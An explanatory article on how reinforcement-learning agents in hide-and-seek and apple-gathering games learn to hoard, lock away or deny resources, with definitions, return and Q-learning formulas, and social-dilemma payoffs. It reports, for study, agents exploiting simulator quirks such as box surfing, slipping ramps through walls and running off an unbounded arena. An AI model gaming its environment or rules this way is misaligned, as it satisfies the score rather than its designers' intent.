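# Resource hoarding and denial learned by game-playing AI agents

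## How game-playing agents learn, and what hoarding, denial and exclusion mean

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The hiders learned to drag the ramps out of the way and lock them before the seekers could climb them. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, not for touching ramps.

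An agent hoards a resource when it keeps more than it has a use for, and denies a resource when it keeps a rival from getting it. Examples come from hide-and-seek, apple-gathering games, simulated economies and commercial strategy games. In the apple-gathering games, agents have learned to knock rivals out of play for a while, which researchers call tagging. The words "hoarding" and "denial" come from human life and suggest greed or malice, so judging whether a program hoards requires definitions based on what the program does and what results. Those definitions depend in turn on how such programs learn.

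### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, then gets a number, called the reward, and a new observation. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an apple-gathering game in which the agent observes nearby grid squares and chooses among eight actions, including stepping, turning and firing a beam. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks up. One complete play of a game, from start to reset, is called an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in the apple-gathering game.

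The agent's policy is the learned function that turns what it observes into its next action. A policy may give one fixed action for each state of the game or, as Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2026), a probability for each action available. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step *t* of an episode of *T* steps as

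$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step *k* and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward. The reward at step *t* counts in full, the next one counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times, and so on to the end of the episode. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. With γ at 0 the agent cares only about the next reward.

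The discount factor, γ, matters a good deal for hoarding and denial because both take time now and bring rewards later, if at all. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value when γ is 0.99 and practically none when γ is 0.9. An agent with the lower γ has almost no reason to spend the opening of a game hoarding resources or denying them to opponents.

How does an act that earns nothing become attractive? The agent, or the algorithm that trains it, keeps estimates of future return. A value function *V*(*s*) gives the expected return from state *s* under the current policy, and an action-value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) gives the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Leibo and colleagues used Q-learning, which corrects these estimates from recorded steps of play:

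$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *s′* is the state that followed and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that locking a ramp earns a reward of 0 but leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 10. If the estimate for locking starts at 0, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.5, one update raises it to 4.95. This increase comes entirely from the rewards expected after locking. Once the estimate exceeds those for the other actions, the agent locks the ramp whenever it is not exploring at random. Baker and colleagues used an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, but there too a second network learned to predict discounted future return and guided the adjustments.

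Q-learning is a kind of model-free learning, in which an agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward, without building a model of the game to search through. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a model-free agent as learning strictly by trial and error, with the odds of one state following another only implicit in its experience. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, instead searches through possible continuations of the game, which requires a model of how the board changes.

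Many of these agents learn by self-play, that is, by training against current or past copies of themselves. Each agent therefore always has an opponent of about the right strength, and each improvement on one side creates a new problem for the other. The resulting sequence of problems is called an autocurriculum. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that, from any one agent's position, the environment appears to change as the other agents learn, so a strategy that worked earlier may no longer work.

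### Hoarding and saving

Hoarding is accumulating or holding more of a resource than the agent will use. American law uses a similar definition. *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, a section of the United States Code (2018) that dates from 1950, prohibits accumulating such materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption", or for resale above prevailing prices. The definition for games excludes resale, because an agent that holds goods back to sell them at a higher price does eventually use them, although this may well count as denial. Biologists use the word more broadly. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* applies it to animals that store food to eat later, which in a game-playing agent is saving.

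The difference between saving and hoarding lies in whether the stock ever gets used, and a game log can show that. The crudest test is the stock left at the end of an episode: the reset wipes it out, so those units never served as supplies. A finer test uses the whole record. If $s_u$ is the agent's stock at step *u*, then

$$h_t = \min_{t \le u \le T} s_u$$

is the part of the stock that sits idle from step *t* onwards. An agent that holds 12 units of wood at step 200, and whose stock never afterwards drops below 7, has had 7 units lying idle since step 200.

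An agent can hold unused stock without hoarding. If it keeps ten units of food in case of a drought that comes in one episode out of five, it will have leftovers in the other four. To allow for this, follow the same policy over many episodes and count as hoarded only what exceeds the largest amount the agent ever draws down. An agent may also have leftovers because it can't observe how much time remains, and so can't tell when to start using up its stock. By Murphy's rough yardstick, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 behaves as if it expected to live on the order of 100 more steps. If it uses one unit every ten steps, it needs about ten units for that period, so a stock of sixty would be unusual.

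*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), a study of agents run by large language models, computes a measure close to this test. Its "Greed Index" is the power that a group of four agents obtains, divided by the power that all four would need to survive the simulation (12.5 units each). The study treats a ratio above 1.0 as a sign of collective hoarding or wasteful management. But power that the agents take and burn raises the index as much as power that they take and keep. The index also doesn't show how power is divided within the group, so the ratio can be exactly 1.0 even if one agent holds nearly everything. Detecting hoarding in the strict sense would also require measuring each agent's unused stock.

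### Denial, taking first, and exclusion

Denial is an act that benefits the agent by reducing a rival's access to a resource or tool. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary consumption, which also reduces a rival's access, since no other agent can eat an apple that has already been eaten. Ecologists met the same problem long ago. DeLong and Vasseur (2011), in *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude*, distinguish exploitation competition, in which others consume or control a resource so that less remains, from interference competition, in which interactions with others reduce access to a resource that is still there. Taking an apple first is exploitation, while tagging a rival who is walking towards an apple is interference. Denial does not match interference exactly, because ecologists put control of a resource under exploitation, and because interference can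 be passive, as when two foragers get in each other's way. Denial also requires that the agent gain from the rival's lost access.

Researchers can test for this by comparing the rival's access with and without the act. If they can restart the game from a saved state, they can replay the moment many times with the act and many times with the agent standing still, recording how many apples the rival reaches or the share of the remaining steps in which it can get to the ramp. If they only have logs, they have to look for similar moments when the agent did not act, and those moments may differ in other ways too.

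Denial and taking a resource first both reduce a rival's access, so researchers tell them apart by replaying the moment with no rival in the game. If the agent still gets the full benefit, it was only taking the resource. Eating an apple, for example, still earns a reward of 1. If the benefit disappears, it depended on the rival. Locking away a ramp or firing a beam earns nothing when nobody else is there to climb the ramp or be hit. This result doesn't prove denial, because a shot fired in self-defence also earns nothing without an attacker. Keeping the rival in the game but giving it unlimited apples elsewhere resolves most of this ambiguity. If the agent still benefits from tagging the rival, that benefit doesn't come from denial.

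The definition of denial refers to access because, in a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Every good move therefore hurts the opponent, and would count as denial if harm alone were enough.

Scores are a poor guide to hoarding, denial and exclusion. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games for groups of learning agents, gives each game its own measure of behaviour because the return alone does not fully capture what agents do. Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by counting how often an agent fired its beam and dividing by the time both agents were in play. This rate is easy to compute, but it counts a beam that misses the same as one that deprives the rival of twenty apples. A comparison of access measures that loss.

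Exclusion is lasting denial that leaves one agent or team in control of a resource or area. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) starts from an economic account in which a fence or some other means reserves a shared resource for a single agent, who then counts as its owner and has a reason to harvest it with restraint. In a log, exclusion appears as a long run of time windows, say of 100 steps each, in which one party harvests a region and its rivals get little or nothing there. Researchers should then disable the suspected owner's means of keeping others out and check that the rivals come back, because they may have stayed away only because they didn't want the region.

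There is no natural cut-off for "lasting". A lock that holds until the reset qualifies. In the game used by Perolat and colleagues, a tag removes a rival for 25 of 1,000 steps, which is too short to qualify on its own, but an agent that tags every visitor to its patch for most of an episode has clearly excluded them. Perolat and colleagues also track equality, defined as one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns. It equals 1 when all agents do equally well and falls to about 0.08 when one agent out of twelve collects everything. Exclusion should lower equality, but a single fast forager among slow ones lowers it too.

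### Where a behaviour comes from

Two agents can produce identical logs but have learned the same behaviour for unrelated reasons, so finding its origin requires examining how each was trained. The designers may have rewarded the behaviour directly, often through reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for intermediate steps such as collecting gold. Or the agent may have copied it from recordings of people playing. If neither is true, and the agent learned the behaviour because it served the rewarded objective, the behaviour is emergent. An accidental habit, such as spinning on the spot before every move with no effect on the agent's return, is not emergent.

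Other writers use the word "emergent" differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that a group exhibits but no member exhibits alone. It distinguishes this from work on tool use by individual agents, giving hide-and-seek as an example of such work. In *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) use the category "analysis of emergent behaviors" for studies that put single-agent algorithms into multi-agent games and examine the result. Behaviour found in these studies need not be emergent in the narrower sense, since the agents may have been rewarded for it directly.

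None of these definitions requires intention, and an agent can deny a rival something without having thought ahead. Explicit planning means comparing possible future sequences of actions before choosing one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning into conditions that researchers can look for inside a network: the agent forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and they influence its actions. A learned heuristic is a rule, acquired in training, that lets an agent respond to a cue without working out the consequences each time. An example is "if an unlocked ramp is in view, lock it." The consequences of locking shaped that rule during training, through updates like the one above.

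The training method alone does not show which of the two an agent uses. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the term "explicit planning" only for agents with a simulator or a learned model of the world, and "implicit planning" for agents that have neither but still behave as though they planned. Bush and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an agent without such a model can also plan if it predicts consequences by some means.

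### Four invented cases

A mining agent builds ships that each use ten units of ore, in episodes of 500 steps, and it can see how much time is left. To help it start learning, its designers add a shaping reward of 0.1 for every unit mined. After training, it ends each episode with about 300 units unspent, while ore remains plentiful for everyone. This is hoarding, and the shaping reward directly encouraged it. There was no denial, because no rival lost access to anything.

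A farming agent that earns reward only for staying alive stores 80 sacks of grain by autumn. It has about five left after a mild winter and none after a hard one. This is saving, because the sacks left over in a mild winter are ones it needs in a hard one. The saving is emergent because nobody rewarded or demonstrated storage.

Another agent learned from recordings of human matches. In the first minute it walls off a quarry, and the wall stands until the end. In replays, the rival collects 5 units of stone with the wall and 50 without it, and the agent wins more often as a result. This is exclusion that the agent copied from people. If further training on wins and losses makes the agent build the wall more reliably, the behavior's origin becomes a mix of imitation and reward.

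An agent that stands on the only square from which anyone can drink at a well is hard to classify. The well gives one unit of water every ten steps, so over 500 steps the agent drinks 50 units and its rival none. If the agent wandered between drinks, each would get 25, so standing still gains it 25 units. But standing still would help even without a rival, because a lone agent that wanders misses some refills and gets 40 units instead of 50. Convenience therefore accounts for 10 of the 25 units, and the rival's lost access for the other 15. Judged by its effects, the behaviour is partly denial, and it is also exclusion because it lasts all episode. To test whether the agent learned it as denial, one could train a second agent alone and see where it stands. If the second agent stays on the square just as consistently, convenience is enough to explain the habit, and shutting out the rival may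 be a side effect. If only agents trained with rivals stay there, they probably learned to do so because it kept the rival from drinking. If the agent trained alone stays half the time and the one trained with a rival always stays, both convenience and denial contributed to the habit, and neither label is enough on its own.

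## Locking tools away in hide-and-seek

At every step of a hide-and-seek game after the opening phase, each hider receives a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any hider, and −1 if a seeker can see even one. Each seeker receives the opposite. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for agents that strayed too far outside the play area, but no reward or penalty for anything else, including moving boxes. Teammates receive the same reward, so a hider behind four walls still gets −1 when a seeker sees its partner in the open.

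### The arena and its rules

An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and every agent's reward is zero. The hiders can spend this preparation phase running, building or doing nothing. Only the remaining 144 steps count toward the score.

The arena contains randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine boxes, some long enough to close a wide gap. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can also turn. It can grab and drag an object in front of it, or lock the object in place. Nobody can move a locked object, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. An agent sees anything unobstructed in front of it, and a range sensor measures the distance to surrounding surfaces.

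Hiders benefit from preparation only through later reward, and Baker and colleagues set the discount factor high, at 0.998. At that setting, a reward on the first step after preparation keeps 83% of its value, measured from the start of the episode. The total discounted reward is about 103 for hiders who stay out of sight for the whole game and about −103 for hiders who are in full view throughout.

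*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes an early version of the arena that had no edges. The hiders grabbed a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran backwards forever, so they always won. They took the wall only for cover and had no need to keep anything from the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

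### Six stages

The agents began by acting randomly and trained through self-play, competing against one another. At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away, both crudely. A hider in the open is easy to see however fast it runs, so hiders gained more from getting behind something as the seekers became better at chasing.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters by dragging boxes together, or up against existing walls, and locking them in place. Chasing didn't work against a closed shelter, so the seekers now earned −1 for step after step and could raise their reward only by finding a way in.

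The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and drop over the wall. Such a long sequence of actions is hard to find by trial and error because a seeker earns nothing extra for moving the ramp or climbing halfway up. Once seekers could do it reliably, a shelter protected the hiders only if no ramp was within the seekers' reach.

The hiders needed just 10 million episodes to respond. During preparation they took the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and locked them. They probably learned this quickly partly because they had spent the previous 85 million episodes dragging and locking boxes, and the same two actions work on ramps.

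Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps. A seeker would walk up the ramp, step onto the box, and ride it across the arena to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. It works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it is not standing on the ground, so a seeker that grips the box beneath it moves the box too. Dharna and colleagues classify box surfing as a simulator bug, though it results from how the designers let agents move rather than from an error in the physics.

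Locking the ramps was no longer enough, because the seekers could ride any loose box. Later in a training run of roughly 480 million episodes, the hiders learned to lock every box they did not need before they started building the shelter. The seekers could still climb the ramps, but they had no loose boxes to ride.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named this kind of sequence an autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, an essay that appeared six months before the hide-and-seek results. They define a new challenge as any change that alters how well one policy does compared with others. When the seekers mastered ramps, for example, an open-topped shelter quickly lost most of its value, although the arena and the reward stayed the same. The essay also describes "exploration by exploitation", in which agents come to try new things without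 any added incentive to explore. Each agent keeps doing what has earned it the most reward so far, and when its opponent changes, the same behaviour leads it into situations it has not met before.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's best reply keeps changing and nobody gets any better. An agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy may have to relearn how when it returns, so successful self-play systems usually keep a varied set of past opponents to train against. In hide-and-seek, the six stages mostly built on one another. Hiders at the last stage still made shelters and locked the ramps, and they also locked the spare boxes. That was the result in this arena and these training runs, but theory does not guarantee it.

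Competition seems to have made the agents' handling of objects purposeful. For comparison, OpenAI, where the team worked, trained agents in the same kind of arena with no opponents and a reward for reaching situations they had rarely seen. Those agents also moved boxes, but with no apparent purpose, and the more of the arena's state the novelty reward covered, the less they interacted with the objects.

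### Are the locks denial?

Locking a ramp reduces the seekers' access to it, but less than it first appears. Seekers can no longer carry the ramp to the shelter, but they can still walk up it where it stands. The hiders had locked two ramps in place at the edge of the arena, and the seekers eventually found a use for them there.

Denial also requires that the hiders gain from the lost access. With no seekers in the game, locking a ramp gains them nothing, so the lock is not useful in its own right. To show that the gain comes through the ramp in particular, one would replay the game from a saved moment with a spare ramp that the seekers can move and the hiders cannot lock. If *G*(*a*) is the hiders' average return after act *a*, and *G*⁺(*a*) the same with the spare ramp present, then

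$$D = [\,G(\text{lock}) - G(\text{wait})\,] - [\,G^{+}(\text{lock}) - G^{+}(\text{wait})\,]$$

is the part of the gain that depends on the seekers having no other way up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that locking raises the hiders' return from 20 to 100 in the ordinary game, and from 20 to 22 when a spare ramp is available. Then *D* is 78, and almost all of the benefit is denial.

Training provided a rough version of this test. Box surfing gave the seekers another way over the wall, so locking the ramps alone no longer protected the shelter. If the hiders had been putting ramps away for some unrelated reason, the habit would not have lost its value. The timing also suggests that they locked ramps to keep the seekers out. The hiders could lock ramps from the first episode, but they did so regularly only after the seekers had learned to climb them.

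Locking unused boxes is denial by the same reasoning, and it is the closest thing in hide-and-seek to hoarding. Only the hiders can unlock a box they have locked, so they control more boxes than they build with. Some of these boxes would sit idle from preparation to reset, but locking them keeps the seekers from riding them, which helps the hiders more than adding them to a wall they don't need. An observer who measured only idle boxes would mistake the hiders for inefficient builders.

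Both kinds of lock last until the reset if the hiders leave them alone, so they also count as exclusion, with the reservation about climbing a locked ramp. The shelters are harder to classify. A closed shelter excludes the seekers from an area for the rest of the game, but its walls also block their view, and the hiders earn their reward by staying out of view. A curtain that anyone could walk through would give some of the same benefit. To measure how much, one could replay games with walls that seekers can see through but not cross, and then with walls they can cross but not see through.

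Reward curves alone would have shown little of this. When two sides improve together, the score can stay level while the play changes completely, or move without any new strategy. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These measures can mislead too, as OpenAI points out. Total movement doesn't show whether a hider took a ramp to the far edge or into its own shelter, so someone still has to watch the games.

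### What the behaviour depended on

The sequence needed a lot of data for each policy update. Baker and colleagues measured batch size in ten-step chunks of play and used 64,000 chunks by default. At that size, a run reached ramp defence, the fourth stage, after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. With 32,000 chunks, training took longer but needed about as many episodes. With 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the episodes allotted, though they might have in a longer run. A lab with less computing power could therefore have run the same game and reported agents that never took the ramps away.

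The agents went through all six stages when the arena had random walls, but got no further than using ramps without them. When the researchers also fixed the boxes and everyone's starting position, the agents learned no tool use at all. In some of the less varied settings, hiders settled for running away with a box as a moving shield. A likely explanation is that a simple trick works every time in a fixed arena, so neither side comes under enough pressure to find anything better. Random starting positions also sometimes put agents right beside a ramp or a half-closed doorway, where they are more likely to discover something useful by accident.

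The agents needed far more training when the researchers gave each one its own lock in place of the team lock, and also when the arena had fewer of the long boxes that make good walls. Baker and colleagues do not isolate why individual locks slow learning. A plausible reason is that a hider can release a box its partner has locked in the wrong place under a team lock, but must wait for the partner to come back under individual locks. One agent's clumsy early experiments can therefore spoil the other's work.

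The last dependence is on a second network, used only in training, that predicts future reward. Baker and colleagues let this network see the whole arena, including everything behind walls, while the policy saw only what the agent could see. When they restricted the second network to the agent's own view, the agents did not progress beyond using ramps. The restriction makes denial especially hard to learn because a hider that has locked a ramp at the far edge and gone back to its shelter can no longer see the ramp. A network with the same limited view cannot reliably distinguish a game where the ramps are locked from one where a seeker is about to arrive with one, so the hider gets little credit for locking them.

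Agents trained with fewer random features or a restricted value network learned to use ramps but not to withhold them, which suggests that denial may be the fragile step. Smaller batches also stopped agents short of ramp defence, but that comparison measured only whether runs reached that stage, so those that failed could have stalled at any earlier point.

Larger teams of hiders locked more boxes in total but fewer per hider. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider and teams of three locked 36% more, so each member locked on average about 63% and 45% as many, respectively, as a lone hider. The arena held at most nine boxes and hiders had 96 steps to prepare, so a single hider could evidently do much of the locking, and additional hiders soon ran out of boxes to lock. Teammates did share the work, but denial on this scale did not require a team.

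### Adding food

Baker and colleagues also tried games with food. In one, the hiders could earn reward from food as well as from staying out of sight, but a hider that went out to eat might be seen. The hiders built walls around the food so that they could eat in hiding. When the area to enclose was too large, they ignored the food and hid as before.

Agents wall off a food supply and sit inside with it, which is a weak case of hoarding under the definitions, although it looks like the clearest one in the study. The hiders ate the food, so they were not holding more than they used. Seekers were rewarded for seeing hiders, so the wall deprived them of a view of their targets rather than of food. It kept them out of an area where the hiders gained cover. The variant does show that the agents were sensitive to the effort of building. The same agents that would enclose a small patch left a large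 one alone, which suggests that they had learned something about when a wall is worth building.

In the other game, the seekers tried to get food and the hiders had to protect it. The hiders trapped the seekers, although another wall, built around the food, would have been an obvious solution.

Trapping the seekers is a purer form of denial than anything in the main game. The food stayed in the open and unlocked, and only the seekers' ability to reach it changed. Ecologists would call this interference, since the resource was still there. A researcher who tracked only the food could easily miss the denial, because there would be no fence, guard or hider near it. Detecting it would require comparing the seekers' access with and without the trap. Trapping the seekers also makes sense as a way to save effort, given what the hiders did with large patches of food in the other variant. A seeker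 takes up little room, so boxing it in needs the same few walls however widely the food is scattered.

### Repeating the experiment

OpenAI released code for building the arenas, but outsiders have found the training hard to repeat. The code's *Issues* page still lists an open question from May 2024 about whether anyone can reproduce the training. One unanswered question is weak evidence, but the batch sizes above suggest one reason an attempt might fail.

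The best partial replication is *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), whose team included Yi Wu, one of the original researchers. It used a smaller arena called the quadrant, which has one room in a corner with a single door. Two hiders played against one seeker, with one box and one ramp that either side could move and lock. The agents went through the same stages in the same order as in 2019: running and chasing, blocking the door with the box, using the ramp to climb in, and defending against the ramp.

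Chen and colleagues wanted agents to reach ramp defence faster. Ordinary self-play starts every episode afresh, so agents spend most of their time on openings they already know. The researchers instead stored situations from earlier games and started many episodes from those. They favoured situations where the estimated value was changing quickly or the two sides' estimates disagreed, since either suggests that the agents still have something to learn. For instance, while the agents were learning to block the door, the method tended to start the hiders inside the room, where they were close to a successful block. Agents trained this way reached ramp defence with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

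Their small arena is simple enough that the researchers know its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can do better by changing alone. Training settled on that equilibrium, which includes ramp defence. In the large arena, ramp defence lasted only until box surfing defeated it after another 270 million episodes. In the small one, it is the final strategy, and a seeker that has lost the ramp has no better reply. Whether denial is stable thus depends on what else the other side can use.

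*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS laboratory, describes hide-and-seek between one hider and one seeker, both run by a model already trained on a vast amount of web material. The hider prepares the scene, then the seeker takes its turn. Each agent sees only a generated first-person picture of the arena and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each agent reviews what went wrong and adds notes to a "playbook" for the next round. The model doesn't change, so all the learning is in the notes. Hiders built a shelter out of panels by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). The agents of 2019 took 25 million and 100 million episodes, respectively.

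The report warns against treating those figures as a direct measure of efficiency. The older agents began with random networks and had to discover that a box blocks a view. The newer ones began with a general knowledge of walls, ramps and hiding, and had to learn to apply it through a camera and a set of controls, so their shelters are not clearly emergent in the sense used here. No designer rewarded building directly, but people have written a great deal about shelters and ladders, and a good deal about the 2019 experiment. A web-trained model's training data may well have included accounts of how the original hiders won. *AgentGarten* describes seekers that moved a ramp closer after a failed jump and hiders that blocked an entrance with a panel, but no hider that took the ramp away or locked up spare panels. The newer agents therefore reached the building and climbing stages within a few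 dozen games, but the report does not describe the denial that followed in 2019. Ramp defence came 10 million episodes after ramp use in that experiment, so the newer, shorter run may simply have ended too early.

### How much of the denial came with the rules?

The most serious objection to drawing strong conclusions from the locked ramps is that the designers built the exclusion into the game. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. In effect, the first team to lock an object owns it, and the simulator enforces that ownership perfectly. A hider never has to guard a ramp or fight a seeker for it. Locking it once during preparation, while the seekers cannot move, keeps it from them for the rest of the game. If either team could undo any lock, a seeker could release the ramp and use it, and locking ramps as the hiders did in the fourth stage would not help them.

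The objection is right about how the hiders exclude the seekers. The locking rule makes the exclusion both permanent and easy, and the ease must matter most in the sixth stage, when the hiders secure every spare box in a large arena. This is feasible when each box takes a single action, but hard to imagine if the hiders had to hide or guard the boxes one by one.

The hiders also kept ramps from the seekers where the lock was no help. Baker and colleagues ran a version of the quadrant game in which nobody could lock the ramp, and the hiders dragged it into their room before closing the door. Dharna and colleagues recount that in the larger arena, some hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, the simulator's handling of contacts let it slip through the outer wall. Neither team could then get the ramp back. Neither method relies on the ownership rule, and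 the designers did not plan the second. At least across training runs, the agents learned something more general than "lock the ramp", since they found other ways to put the ramp out of reach when they had no lock to use.

The quadrant result still depends partly on the game's rules, because the hiders had a head start and a room with a door. A seeker free to move from the first step could have reached the ramp first, or blocked the doorway while the hiders were dragging it in. The preparation phase may help the hiders more than the lock does. It gives them 96 steps of sole control over every object in the arena, and every form of ramp defence in these games uses that time.

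The opposed rewards raise a different difficulty, which changing the lock would not remove. Every step on which a seeker sees a hider lowers the hiders' reward by exactly as much as it raises the seekers'. A ramp that helps the seekers therefore hurts the hiders by the same amount, and a hider that learns well enough will end up removing it whenever that is easy to do. Given these rewards, it would have been more surprising if good hiders had left the ramps alone. Denial was emergent, since the designers did not specify it and the hiders went through 100 million episodes without it. But the designers did choose a contest in which denying the other side a useful tool was almost certain to help.

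For that reason the experiment is better evidence about how agents learn to deny rivals a tool than about how often they will want to. It shows that learners starting from nothing can discover that withholding a tool increases their reward, with no reward for the intermediate steps and no example to copy. Whether they planned this or found it by trial and error is a separate question. The experiment cannot show what the same learners would do if the seekers' goal did not conflict with the hiders' goal. To test that, one could keep the arena, ramps and locks, but reward the seekers for reaching a platform accessible only by ramp and the hiders for staying in a room of their own. A hider that still locked the ramps would be denying a rival for no gain, and one would have to look for the reason in its earlier training. If the platform held a limited supply of something both sides could use,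 locking the ramps might again benefit the hiders, this time because of scarcity and not because the designers had set the two teams' scores against each other.

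## Removing rivals and holding territory in apple-gathering games

Gathering is the two-player apple game of Leibo and colleagues described earlier. An agent loses nothing when its rival picks an apple. If an agent hits its rival twice with its beam, the rival is tagged and removed from the game for a set number of steps. The tag itself brings no reward to the agent that fired and no penalty to the one it hit. Firing is worthwhile only because the rival cannot pick apples while it is out of the game.

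Hide-and-seek sets the two teams' scores against each other by design, but in Gathering any conflict comes from the supply of apples. A picked apple grows back after a fixed delay, which Leibo and colleagues lengthened to make apples scarce and shortened to make them plentiful. They separately varied how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a tag removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the rate of firing, it almost always increased it.

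### A social dilemma between two apple pickers

If neither agent fires, both can pick apples for the whole episode. Each would do better by tagging the other and having the apples to itself, but if both try this, they spend much of the episode shooting or sitting out. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent has an incentive to act in a way that leaves them all worse off if they all do it.

Game theorists define social dilemmas exactly for games in which two players each make one choice, to cooperate or to defect. Let *R* be what each player gets if both cooperate and *P* what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* (for temptation) and the cooperator gets *S* (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma when

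$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

Under the first two conditions, mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and cooperating alone. The third rules out games in which the pair would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. The last condition supplies the temptation. If *T* > *R*, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, a motive known as greed. If *P* > *S*, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, a motive known as fear. The three classic examples differ in which of these motives they contain:

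| Game | *R* | *S* | *T* | *P* | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

An agent in Gathering makes a thousand moves per episode, and no single move counts as cooperating or defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the two labels to whole policies. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals seldom fired, and the researchers counted these as cooperative. They counted policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defecting. They then paired policies drawn from the two groups for an episode and recorded the scores. Two cooperative policies gave an estimate of *R*, two defecting ones an estimate of *P*, and a mixed pair estimates of *S* and *T*. For each combination of regrowth delay and removal time, they repeated this until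 the averages settled.

Most of the combinations that met the inequalities were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was present because an agent that removed a peaceful rival could take all the apples. Fear was present because two aggressive agents tended to take turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had any time alone with them. Tagging was therefore the better choice against either kind of opponent.

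The payoffs are estimates of what these policies earned, and the two groups may have differed in more than how readily they fired. An agent trained among plentiful apples has had little practice at reaching a scarce one first, which would lower its score against any rival. Matching each aggressive agent against a copy of itself with the beam disabled would separate the effect of firing from the effect of skill at reaching apples.

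### When tagging pays

An agent that wants to tag its rival must stop picking apples for a while to chase and aim, and it gains only afterwards. Whether this pays depends on the discount factor, as an example with assumed numbers shows. Suppose two agents share a steady supply of apples equally. Tagging takes one of them five steps, during which it picks nothing, and it then has all the apples for 25 steps. If the whole supply counts as 1 per step, the agent gives up a half on each of the first five steps and gains an extra half on each of the next 25. Its net gain is

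$$\Delta(\gamma) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\gamma^{k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=5}^{29}\gamma^{k}$$

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the default in Gathering, an agent that tags a rival gives up 2.45 in discounted reward and gains 10.56. With γ at 0.8, it gives up 1.68 and gains only 0.82, so it would do better to keep picking apples. The loss and gain are equal at a γ of about 0.87, where a reward five steps away is worth roughly half as much as one now. Leibo and colleagues likewise found that trained agents with a higher discount factor took to tagging more readily.

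The same sum helps explain the effect of removal time. With γ at 0.99, tagging is worthwhile only if the rival stays out for at least six steps, and every further step adds to the gain. With γ at 0.8, tagging would not be worthwhile even if the rival never came back. Longer removals should therefore make patient agents more aggressive but have no effect on very impatient ones.

Abundance reduces the benefit of removing a rival. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every three steps because it has to walk between apples. If one apple grows every four steps, two agents each get one every eight steps, and removing the rival doubles an agent's intake. If two apples grow every three steps, both agents are already picking as fast as they can. Removing the rival then adds nothing, and the agent loses five steps of picking, or about 1.7 apples.

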